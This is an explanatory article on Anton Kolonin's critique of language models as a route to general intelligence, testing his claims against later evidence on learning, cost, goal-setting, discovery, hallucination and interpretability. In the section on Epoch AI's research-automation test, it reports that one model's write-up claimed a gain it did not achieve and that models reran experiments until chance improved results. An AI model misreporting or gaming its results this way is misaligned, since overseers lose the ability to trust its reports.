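# Anton Kolonin's critique of large language models as a path to general intelligence

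## Who Kolonin is, and how the view of language models changed after ChatGPT

Anton Kolonin is a Russian artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and developer who argues that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not become general intelligence on their own. He says they stop learning once their training ends, produce fluent falsehoods, and store knowledge in a form nobody can read and check. In his view, AI fit for serious work would have to combine neural networks with explicit logic.

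According to Math-Net.Ru, a Russian mathematics portal, Kolonin works at Novosibirsk State University and holds the Russian degree of candidate of technical sciences, which is close to a PhD. *Decentralized AI marketplace SingularityNET, Integrating social intelligence services Aigents* (Kolonin, 2018) also lists Kolonin as founder of Aigents, which makes a software assistant that gathers information online for its user, and as architect at SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Kolonin also takes part in AGIRussia, a Russian-speaking community of developers who hold weekly online seminars on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

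Kolonin makes most of the argument in essays for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank whose author page lists six articles and a 2018 working paper by Kolonin. The articles are general reviews of AI, with a fair amount on drones, sanctions and Russia's technological lag. Four of them appeared between late 2021 and autumn 2024, some before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and some after. They also report what people in the AGIRussia community said or how they voted, which is easy to mistake for Kolonin's own opinion.

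### Language models and symbolic AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on a very large body of text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Training then slightly adjusts the parameters so that the one that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After many repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and habits of argument, because all of these help it predict the text. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism uses information from other parts of the passage to process each part.

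A second round of training, on sample answers and human ratings, turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed after that, so what a user types (the prompt) is input to the network but doesn't change them. Much of Kolonin's critique depends on this fact.

Symbolic AI instead starts with concepts and rules that a person can read, and a program draws conclusions from them. Kolonin (2020), in *От узкого и слабого к сильному и общему* ("From weak and narrow to strong and general"), gave the toy example that something is a horse if it has hooves and a tail and is either brown or both white and black. The slide shows a small network of summing units beside the rule, with weights such as 0.5 and 1.0. If a unit fires when its weighted inputs add up to at least 1, two inputs weighted 0.5 fire it only together, which amounts to AND, while either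 of two inputs weighted 1.0 can fire it alone, which amounts to OR. The same knowledge can therefore be written as a rule or as a set of weights. Anyone can translate between the two when there are five features, but nobody can do so in full when there are billions of parameters.

The two traditions have competed for some sixty years, and Kolonin told their history in the essay *Is it Time for Neuro-Symbolic Integration?* It dates from early 2020, since it announces a conference for late June of that year, and it does not mention language models. It calls for "explainable AI", which can give people its reasons, and for "transfer learning", in which knowledge passes from one system to another or between a system and a person. It also lists four defects of neural networks: they are black boxes; they generalise poorly, so that a network trained on standard photographs mistakes a stranded whale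 for an elephant; small changes to an image can fool them; and training on new material can erase what they learned before. The list predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it is a useful baseline for Kolonin's later writing.

### The definition of general intelligence

Kolonin measures all these systems against one definition of general intelligence. Kolonin's fullest account of its origin, from late 2022, combines the definitions of four AI theorists (Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter) into "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited resources". These essays use "strong AI" to mean the same thing.

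The wording of Kolonin's definition varies slightly between texts. The 2020 slides add "minimizing risks". In the autumn 2024 essay, Kolonin credits Peter Voss instead of Hutter and makes adaptation part of the definition, requiring the system to adjust when its environment changes and learn new behaviour in new environments. He also restates this as an optimisation problem with many inputs and outputs, any of which may change, and with time and energy among the quantities to minimise.

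The extra clause in the 2024 wording excludes any language model that learns nothing after its training. Under the 2022 wording, such a model could still qualify if it reached enough hard goals with few enough resources. The early 2020 essay already included the phrase "adapting to the environment through learning", so Kolonin did not invent the clause to exclude ChatGPT. But the strict 2024 verdict depends on which wording is used.

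A second difficulty is that the definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree but sets no threshold. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) write that the level of intelligence depends on how many parameters the environment and the goals have, and on how complex their structure is. On this reading, a thermostat has a little intelligence and a person has a lot. To say that a system "falls short", one must also decide how much it has to adapt and with how few resources, and Kolonin gives no figure for either.

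### Four essays, from late 2021 to autumn 2024

The first of the four essays dates from the last weeks of 2021, since it cites a network that the Chinese company Alibaba created that November and places the AGI-2022 conference in the following year. In it, Kolonin called the deepest neural networks "high-performance and high-cost associative memory devices". An associative memory takes a fragment and returns whatever usually goes with it. Kolonin allowed that such a device can outdo people in speed and volume, but he said that it does not adapt to new conditions unless somebody retunes it by hand, and that it does not build causal models of the world. He also quoted with approval a participant in a September 2021 workshop of computational linguists, who said "there is no intelligence there".

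Yet Kolonin wrote in the same essay that the further development of "foundation models", very large networks trained on broad data such as text and images, can be seen as the closest achievement on the way to AGI. The two statements are compatible because the closest achievement may still be far from the goal. Kolonin tried to show how far by comparing networks with brains. Alibaba's network had 10 trillion parameters, which looks close to the number of synapses in a human brain, but Kolonin argued that a synapse does more than a parameter. Dendrites, the branches that carry signals into a neuron, process information themselves, and several chemical messengers can act at one synapse. Kolonin concluded that existing networks are "dozens of orders of magnitude" below the brain in complexity. Even two dozen would be a factor of a trillion trillion, and the essay gives no calculation to support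 a number that large.

*A review of the year's defining trends in Artificial Intelligence* followed a year later. It refers to the "outgoing year", to the AGI-2022 conference held in August, and to video generators that Facebook and Google had announced a month before, in the autumn of 2022. Kolonin was therefore probably writing in November. The review does not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on the last day of that month.

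Kolonin gave most of the credit for impressive output to the human operator, who tries one wording after another until the system produces something close to what they wanted, then picks one result out of hundreds. He compared this to fortune-tellers who stir the coffee grounds until the pattern will convince the client. This was a fair description of how many people made pictures with the image generators of 2022. But Kolonin applied it to "almost all" achievements of large networks, a claim that would fail as soon as ordinary users got usable answers at the first attempt.

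*New technological breakthroughs in AI* describes GPT-4, the call for a six-month pause in AI development and Italy's recent ban on ChatGPT, which suggest it was written in April 2023. Less than six months after the previous review, Kolonin wrote that the Turing test had been passed "in all earnestness". In this test, which the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human being. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman had formally passed in 2014, but its developers then disclosed that it was a large decision tree they had written by hand over several dozen man-years. Critics concluded that a test that can be passed this way is a poor measure of intelligence. That objection does not apply to ChatGPT, which learned to converse from data.

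The essay's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that models such as ChatGPT converse like people. Kolonin pointed to 100 million users, most of whom found the answers human enough, and to a verbal IQ score of 155, above 99.9% of a comparison group of 2,450 people. But users who know they are talking to a machine are not taking part in a Turing test, and the training text may well contain questions similar to those in the IQ test. Kolonin noted that ChatGPT's programming advice works when similar solutions could have been in the training data, but did not apply the same reservation to the IQ score. The conclusion has nevertheless held up.

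Kolonin's practical claims were more modest and better grounded. He wrote that, for the first time in half a century of research on language processing, a program could summarise texts well enough for everyday use. He thought language models could raise the productivity of people who work with text, images and simple code, as long as someone checked the output as they would a junior assistant's work. He also wrote that matching or even surpassing most people in cognitive capacity looked "much more realistic than it was just a year ago".

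Kolonin also reported a poll from the AGIRussia community on how close GPT was to AGI. Of those who voted, 3% answered that GPT already was AGI, 15% called it almost AGI but in need of several fundamental revisions, 37% considered it an integral part of AGI to which many more important things must be added, and 24% called it a road into a dead end. The remaining 21% may have chosen an unlisted option such as "I am no judge", which drew 19% in another poll in the same essay, on whether to ban networks smarter than GPT-4. The essay does not give the number of voters.

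The numbers come from readers of one specialist channel in one month. Kolonin does not say how, or whether, he voted. The essay's summary of the result is slightly inaccurate. It describes the first two groups together as people who think GPT-4 has reached AGI or that the missing improvements "are not critical", although the 15% had chosen an answer that called for fundamental changes. The arguments Kolonin relayed for seeing language models as a dead end included their energy use, lack of logical reasoning and inability to set goals. The inability to set goals had also come up at a seminar as the key missing ingredient. Kolonin had made several of the same points in his own earlier articles, so his report of the debate partly presents his own side.

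*Challenges for LLM/GPT to achieve AGI* says it was written a year and a half after the 2023 essay, which means about October 2024. It treats as recent *Situational Awareness*, a forecast that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June of that year. Kolonin noted that more and more scientists and developers expected AGI within a few years, repeated that language models had essentially passed the Turing test, and then compared ChatGPT with the definition of general intelligence. He wrote that ChatGPT produced very good text quickly, but did not learn to adapt to new environments and needed far too much computing power, so it "still falls short of general intelligence".

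A system can pass Turing's test without meeting Kolonin's definition, because the test concerns conversation and the definition does not mention it. Kolonin's tone was sharper in 2024 than in 2023 because his focus had shifted from what people could now do with these systems to what the systems still lacked.

### What moved and what stayed

The estimate of language models' capability rose steeply between November 2022 and April 2023 and did not fall afterward. People still had a role, but it shifted from coaxing results out of the model in 2022 to critically reviewing its output by 2023.

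The role Kolonin gave language models also changed, though less than it may appear. By 2020, before ChatGPT, he already wanted hybrids in which a neural network supplies fast intuition and a logical system supplies slow reasoning, modeled on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1" and "System 2". The 2023 essay specifically proposed a language model as the neural network, combined with logical inference.

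From 2020 to 2024, Kolonin objected that neural networks are opaque and cannot keep learning. He added cost as an objection only in late 2021; his early 2020 essay had counted cheap computing among the reasons they succeeded. The stranded whale and the fooled image recogniser do not appear after 2020. After ChatGPT appeared, he raised a new objection, that language models produce fluent falsehoods, which specialists call hallucinations. He described this as a worry about "fantasy" in 2023, and by 2024 he considered it the main obstacle to wide use.

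### The papers of 2025 and 2026

The last essay listed on the Council's page is from autumn 2024. Kolonin's later statements are in research papers, the latest from March 2026. In September 2025, Колонин и Крюков (2025) kept the definition in *Вычислительная концепция психики*, the Russian version of the paper by Kolonin and Krykov. They likened deep neural networks to the subconscious, which makes reflex decisions, while conscious thought makes plans.

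The English version of March 2026 goes further into the mathematics, and one formula in it shows compactly where a language model now stands in Kolonin's scheme. Kolonin and Krykov describe an agent that learns how useful it is to pass from one state to another. The learning function $L$ has three inputs:

$$L\big(x\cdot(y_t-y_{t+1}),\; s'_t-s_t,\; E(a_t)\big)$$

The first input is the satisfaction of needs: $y$ records how unsatisfied each need is at a given moment and $x$ how much each need matters, so the product is large when an important need has just been met. The second is the gap between the state the agent expected, $s'$, and the state that came about, $s$. The third, $E$, is the energy efficiency of the action $a$. According to the paper, the first input alone gives classical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, and the second alone gives the classical training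 of transformers, which learn by predicting. A language model therefore covers only the second of the three inputs, since it predicts but has no needs of its own and no energy budget.

That fits a model that has had only its first round of training better than it fits a chatbot. Developers also train chatbots with rewards based on human ratings, as Kolonin had noted in 2024, so chatbots do receive something like the first input, but the needs involved are those of the users and the company.

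The same paper contains the most sceptical sentence in all these texts: "Today, intelligence exists only in living systems". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition of intelligence, which applies "regardless of whether" a system is alive and allows for degrees, or with Kolonin's 2023 essay, which held that AI had already shown abilities close to human ones in certain respects. The paper gives no argument for the claim and does not test it against a language model; in its only experiment, a small agent is taught to play ping-pong against a wall.

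Kolonin's position on memory has softened. People gradually move what matters from short-term into long-term memory, and in 2024 he wrote that nothing like this happens in language models. In *Cognitive architecture and behavioral model based on social evidence and resource constraints* (2026), he says that systems built on language models "currently lack" this ability, and he points to research on models that evolve as they are used.

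## Whether a language model can adapt, set goals and find new knowledge

Kolonin's verdict of 2024, that ChatGPT falls short of general intelligence, rests on an argument he never set out in one place. Its parts come from three essays, and some of them are other people's opinions that he passed on from the AGIRussia community. Put together, the argument has six premises:

1. Training happens once, and afterwards it is very difficult to change what the model knows. Kolonin asserted this in 2024.
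2. Nothing from a conversation passes into the model's long-term memory. This is also Kolonin's own claim from 2024.
3. Training and running the model take too much computing power. Kolonin argued this in 2021 and 2024, and in 2023 he also listed it among other people's objections.
4. The model sets no goals. In 2023 Kolonin reported this from a community seminar, and added in his own voice that chatbots are "reactive".
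5. The model can only fit its training data. Kolonin reported this in 2023 as part of the case for calling the technology a dead end.
6. The model builds no causal picture of the world, so it cannot produce new knowledge. Kolonin asserted this in 2021 about the largest neural networks of the time.

Even if all six were true, not all would count against Kolonin's definition of general intelligence, which does not specify who sets the goals.

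Two of the theorists whose definitions Kolonin draws on had made a similar case in 2023. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) described language models as "closed-scope" AI, which handles a huge range of tasks, but only of kinds that already appear on the internet. He concluded that improving such models step by step would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing, though they could form a significant part of a larger system. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) put more weight on learning, objecting that a pre-trained model acquires almost none of its knowledge interactively or in real time, and that a network can get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting). Unlike Goertzel, they thought hardware might not be a major bottleneck.

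In his 2024 essay, Kolonin shares Voss's complaint about learning and adds one about computing that is closer to Goertzel's. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all three belong to the same small research community and each was working on a rival design.

### What it costs to teach a model something new

Kolonin wrote that training ChatGPT takes over a month on a cluster of graphics cards and would take over 300 years on a single card. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, so about 3,600 cards could finish in one month if the work divided evenly among them. Later in the essay he gives the training time as a month and a half, which lowers the estimate to 2,400 cards. Both estimates are far below the hundreds of thousands of cards in other clusters he mentions.

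The model also does not need to be trained separately for each user. Dividing 300 card-years among the 100 million users of 2023 gives about a minute and a half of one card's time per user.

His more important claim is that the same expense recurs whenever the model has to learn something substantial. To fine-tune it on a large new dataset with new kinds of task, he wrote, "we will have to start from scratch". This is wrong about fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network from the parameters it already has, usually on far less data than the first time. The second round of training that produces a chatbot is an example of fine-tuning.

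For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked two models to invent a better method for this later stage of training. Each model had 3,000 card-hours for all its attempts, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Kolonin's 300 years are 2.6 million card-hours, nearly 900 times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the network in the experiment was probably much smaller than ChatGPT.

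Kolonin's worry still has some basis. Catastrophic forgetting is real, and developers guard against it by mixing old training material with the new, which adds to the cost. Companies often train a new network when they want a much stronger model, but that doesn't mean every new body of knowledge requires one.

### Learning while the parameters stay fixed

A model can also pick up something new without further training. It can learn from the prompt, as when a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar board game and then asks for sensible moves. It can also use external memory, where the program around the model saves notes in a file or database and puts the relevant ones into later prompts. Kolonin granted that changing the prompt changes the answers, but replied that "the model is static nonetheless". The network is static, but his definition concerns what a system achieves, and a system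 can include external memory.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar games and measures how well it explores and adapts. The score can depend heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning and moves the model can still see. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined its model's poor score and found that the standard test program discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

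OpenAI's test gives some support to Kolonin's earlier complaint that a session which outgrows its limit overwrites its own context, because it shows how harmful that loss can be. But OpenAI repaired a good part of the damage by handling the text better, without retraining the model.

Newer models also carry more over from one game to the next. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Ten games are still far short of the lifelong learning Kolonin has in mind, in which a system accumulates experience for as long as it runs. A store of notes that grows for years becomes hard to search, and the model can use only what the search finds. Kolonin's premise about memory is still right about an ordinary network, but it leaves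 out the systems people now build around one, such as these stores of notes.

In 2024 Kolonin saw only one step in this direction, reinforcement learning from human feedback. He wrote that it reuses the dialogue logs of all user sessions in the next cycle of training, which again takes between a month and 300 years. He misdescribed the method, which doesn't depend on users' conversations, although a company may add material from them. In the standard form, paid raters usually compare several answers to each prompt in a sample and mark the better one. A second network learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then produces many answers, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the likelihood of answers that the second network scores highly.

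Reinforcement learning adds to a model's original training rather than repeating it. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a second stage after pretraining that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kolonin is right that reinforcement learning is not lifelong learning, since it normally ends before release.

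### Whether the models are too expensive

Kolonin's definition of intelligence includes limited resources, so the resources a model uses count against it even when it succeeds. He wrote in 2024 that running models like ChatGPT takes as much energy as cryptocurrency mining, but gave no figures. In 2023 he had written that using a chatbot in place of an ordinary web search costs ten times as much. This comparison is fair for questions that a search would answer, but it has little bearing on requests to write a program, which a search engine can't carry out.

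The computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, including some of the most capable models anywhere. It cites Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that outsiders had generally guessed too high and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. The very strongest models may have used more.

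Even so, a card that performed $10^{15}$ useful operations every second would need about 3,200 years to perform $10^{26}$, ten times Kolonin's figure. And companies have used the gains in efficiency to do more rather than to spend less. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in the whole of 2023.

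The objection about cost still has some force. Kolonin also had a political reason to care about cost. He wanted such systems to run at least on a company's own server, inside its own country, so that nobody would depend on a foreign cloud that might cut them off. This requirement is separate from whether a model is intelligent, by any definition.

### Goals

In 2023 a chatbot typically answered a request and waited for the next one. By 2026 models could work for more than a day on a single instruction, and Anthropic has published a detailed account of one such case. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. The hypothesis, then still open, is a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

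The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner asked it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound. According to Anthropic, the model then had the agents search for counterexamples, download 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result, and prove the bound again from scratch. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going".

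The system chose its own intermediate goals, so "reactive" is a poor word for it. But Sumner chose the final goal, working on the Riemann hypothesis, and decided to continue after the first failure. The objection from the seminar therefore still applies, but only to the choice of final goal.

Whether a language model's inability to set its own goals is a defect depends on what one wants. Kolonin's definition covers reaching goals, and most employees also work towards goals that somebody else sets. The proactive behaviour he described in 2023 went much further, with a system steering its user in a direction "necessary and beneficial for the system itself". He then asked how much goal-setting people could safely delegate. A developer who thinks the answer is "not much" will deliberately leave this ability out, so its absence is little evidence of what language models could do.

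### New knowledge

In 2023, Kolonin reported an objection he called "fundamental", that GPT-4's design makes it a "perfect approximator", which can only fit its model to a body of text by predicting the next word. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it leaves open what a network has to learn to predict well. For example, being able to calculate helps a network predict the last line of a calculation it hasn't seen. The description also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a solution that works even if no one has written it down.

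Strong evidence against the objection came in October 2026, from a problem in logic called 3-SAT. The input is a formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The task is to determine whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. There are $2^n$ assignments to check. Faster methods than checking them all existed, but their worst-case running time was still exponential. The exponential time hypothesis was that this is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short account.

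Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation $o(n)$ stands for an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. For example, a hypothetical exponent of $n/\log_2 n$ would be about a tenth of $n$ with 1,024 variables and about a twentieth with a million, and it would keep shrinking relative to $n$. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a harder problem. The proof has a formal version in Lean, a program that checks every step.

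According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced a similar result from its own internal model, reached independently at about the same time.

This is hard to call fitting a body of text, because there was no such algorithm to copy and much of the research literature used the hypothesis as a working assumption. A machine that could only continue familiar arguments would have kept using that assumption. Kolonin's 2021 claim that neural networks cannot generate new knowledge is false of the models of 2026.

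Kolonin argued that networks cannot find new knowledge because they cannot pick out phenomena in their surroundings and connect them into causal models of the world. The 3-SAT result is a theorem about logical formulas and involves no causes, so it leaves open how well language models reason about cause and effect. But even if they lack causal models, it does not follow that they cannot find new knowledge.

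The results were much weaker in the Epoch AI experiment, where the task was to improve the training of AI models. Owen and Bye tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models worked without internet access and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared at similar running times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to its write-up.

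Owen and Bye also ran the task on newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models did better but still fell short of the original, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

This test covered only one invention, with a fixed budget. Epoch AI had also picked a successful paper as the target, and most human researchers with 3,000 card-hours would not come up with SDPO either. The mathematical results are biased the other way, because companies are more likely to publish attempts that worked. Part of the gap is probably because mathematical work is easier to check. A proof checker can quickly establish for certain whether a step holds, whereas a training experiment is slow and its result depends partly on luck. Both of Owen and Bye's models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better result by chance. In much of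 the world outside mathematics, feedback is also slow and partly random, and Kolonin's definition requires success in such complex environments too.

AI seems to contribute more to research when people work alongside it. The evaluation group METR studied this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

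Language models still struggle with ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The finding in October was that the models could not yet automate this work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

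## Whether a language model can be trusted: hallucination, grounding and interpretability

A language model may invent a court case even if it can find a new algorithm. In 2024 Kolonin traced such hallucinations to gaps in the training data. He wrote that when the data contain too little about a question's subject, the model produces text that is grammatical and resembles its training text, but its content is wrong. Larger models do this less often than smaller ones, but all of them do it.

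### Answers that sound right

This account fits the way language models work, since a model assigns probabilities to the next word whether or not its training covered the subject. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". But if the text is "The judge in the case was" and the case hardly appeared in the training text, the probability spreads over many plausible surnames. The system picks one, and the resulting sentence reads as well as a true one.

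Besides missing data, hallucination can also come from scoring that rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" only when $p$ is above one half. Developers can therefore reduce hallucination by changing the scoring, without any new data about judges.

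In 2023 Kolonin contrasted chatbots with search engines. If a Google search finds nothing, the user learns that the information is probably not there and has to work out an answer alone. A chatbot gives an answer anyway, and the user can't tell whether it is fact, fantasy or a politically slanted reading from the training data. Kolonin's example of fantasy was a chatbot's tale about tank units in Alexander the Great's army.

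The contrast has weakened since then because models now decline more questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, the journalist Taylor Voss (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the November 2026 version, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, it defined this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. If that definition still applies, the model declined or only partly answered about 23 of every 24 questions it failed to get right. For those questions, the user gets something like an empty search result.

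Chatbots did worse on questions about voting logistics. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put such questions to seven chatbots. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

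The 14% is not comparable with the 4.2% because it is a share of all answers and includes outdated ones. An outdated answer can send a voter to the wrong place just as a hallucination can, but it may once have been true, so it is not a hallucination in Kolonin's sense. It has more to do with the model's fixed training, and the remedy is to look up the current official page.

Kolonin thought chatbots were effective assistants for a thoughtful expert but would surely get a "clueless outsider" into trouble. Court records suggest that expertise is not enough, since lawyers who know how to look up a case have filed AI citations without checking them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations that AI had made up, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case the court fined attorneys more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and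 eight fabricated quotations. Many more lawyers were using the models and more people were looking for such errors, so the increase does not mean that models became less reliable.

### Two meanings of grounding

People often propose "grounding" models to make them more reliable, and Kolonin uses this idea in his essays in two senses that are easy to confuse.

In late 2021 Kolonin wrote about connecting information from different senses. A system that links the word "courthouse" with pictures of courthouses and the sounds inside one has grounded the word in its surroundings, and can build a coherent picture of the world. He took the idea from a 2020 round table of the AGIRussia community, which named this ability among the first requirements for consciousness in an artificial system. He counted OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which learned from pairs of texts and images, as progress in this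 direction, though he was not writing about reliability.

By 2024 Kolonin was writing about grounding a model's answers in structured knowledge, meaning a knowledge graph that people have checked. This kind of grounding ties a claim to something outside the model, such as an entry in a register of court decisions.

Grounding a model in images and sound does not ground it in factual records, or vice versa. A model trained on a million photographs of courthouses can still invent a court ruling. Only grounding in records directly addresses hallucination, so progress with images and sound does little to prevent false citations.

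### Why symbolic knowledge came back, and who has to write it

Kolonin saw an irony in this remedy. Neural networks seemed to have beaten symbolic AI and made hand-written knowledge unnecessary, but when companies began using language models, they needed such knowledge to keep the answers sensible.

His example is Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis to businesses and armed forces. According to Kolonin, it uses knowledge graphs in three places: to add labels for meaning to training data, to put relevant facts into the prompt, and to filter the answers. Suppose a hospital manager asks where to find a spare ventilator. The graph might record that ventilator 12 is in the east wing and free. The program puts both facts into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. If the answer mentions a ventilator 15, a filter can look for that machine in the graph, find nothing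 and block the answer.

The example is weaker evidence than Kolonin suggested. He gave no figures for how often Palantir's systems hallucinated with and without the graphs. Palantir had also been selling software built around ontologies for years before it started using language models, which is when Kolonin wrote that it had to look for such a solution. It may have chosen graphs because it already had them. Other developers often ground answers in ordinary documents, which a search program finds and puts into the prompt. This needs no graph, although someone still has to write the documents and keep them correct.

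The main difficulty, as Kolonin pointed out, is that people build these graphs by hand. In 2024 he saw no good fully automatic method on the market or in the research literature, though researchers were working on one, some with language models. Until such a method exists, the remedy is limited to subjects that somebody has described by hand. A hospital can list its ventilators, but people also ask chatbots about Roman law and knitting patterns, and much of the appeal of a language model is that nobody had to prepare for those questions.

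### Explaining a decision and reading a model

Kolonin distinguishes explainability, the ability to give a reason for a decision after it is made, from interpretability, the ability to read and check what a model has learned before anyone uses it.

A slide in Kolonin's *On Cognitive Architectures for Interpretable Strong/General AI* (2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation. A person describes a case to a neural network and asks what to do, and the network recommends an action. The person doubts the recommendation and asks why, but the only reason the network gives is that it was trained that way. When the person asks how to correct the mistake, the network asks for more training data.

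A 2026 chatbot would do better in that conversation, because it would give a detailed reason and the user could correct it in the next sentence. But the reason is also generated text, and it may not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation. Kolonin raised a related worry in late 2021. He wrote that companies could already generate explanations good enough for the law, but he thought this was not enough, because a belated explanation "can no longer bring back human lives".

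His 2024 argument for interpretability has four premises:

1. People should leave decisions about life, health and security only to AI they can trust.
2. To trust an AI system, they must be able to check what it has learned before they use it.
3. Neural networks do not allow this check.
4. Symbolic knowledge, such as a knowledge graph, does allow it.

If all four are true, neural networks alone are unfit for such decisions. Kolonin was more careful in two places. He called symbolic knowledge "one way" to make a model checkable, which leaves room for others, and he wrote that getting structured knowledge out of a neural network takes extra effort, not that it is impossible.

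Kolonin's argument for interpretability concerns whether a model is fit for use, not whether it is intelligent. He wrote that the issue "goes beyond the definition of AGI", and he covered the definition of intelligence and the importance of interpretability as separate topics in his 2021 slides. A table of dangerous drug combinations is easy to check despite having no general intelligence, while nobody can read the brain of an intelligent surgeon. An opaque model could fully meet Kolonin's definition of intelligence and still be unfit, by his standard, to prescribe medicine.

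The first premise is hard to reject, but applying it can do harm. Kolonin acknowledged in late 2021 that restrictions on opaque AI could keep it out of places where it would help, such as mass diagnosis during the Covid-19 pandemic, when there were too few trained medical staff. If the alternative is no diagnosis at all, refusing the opaque system also puts lives at risk.

### Trust without reading: the case of Waymo

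People trust surgeons who have passed exams and practised for years under supervision, without inspecting their brains. They can come to trust machines in a similar way. Waymo's driverless taxis run on software that relies heavily on neural networks, and they provide more than half a million rides a week to passengers who have never inspected that software. The taxis are not chatbots, so their record is weak evidence about language models, but it is relevant to the second premise.

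Waymo reports that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study of about 50 million miles found a similar pattern, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

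On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July, Sataua reports.

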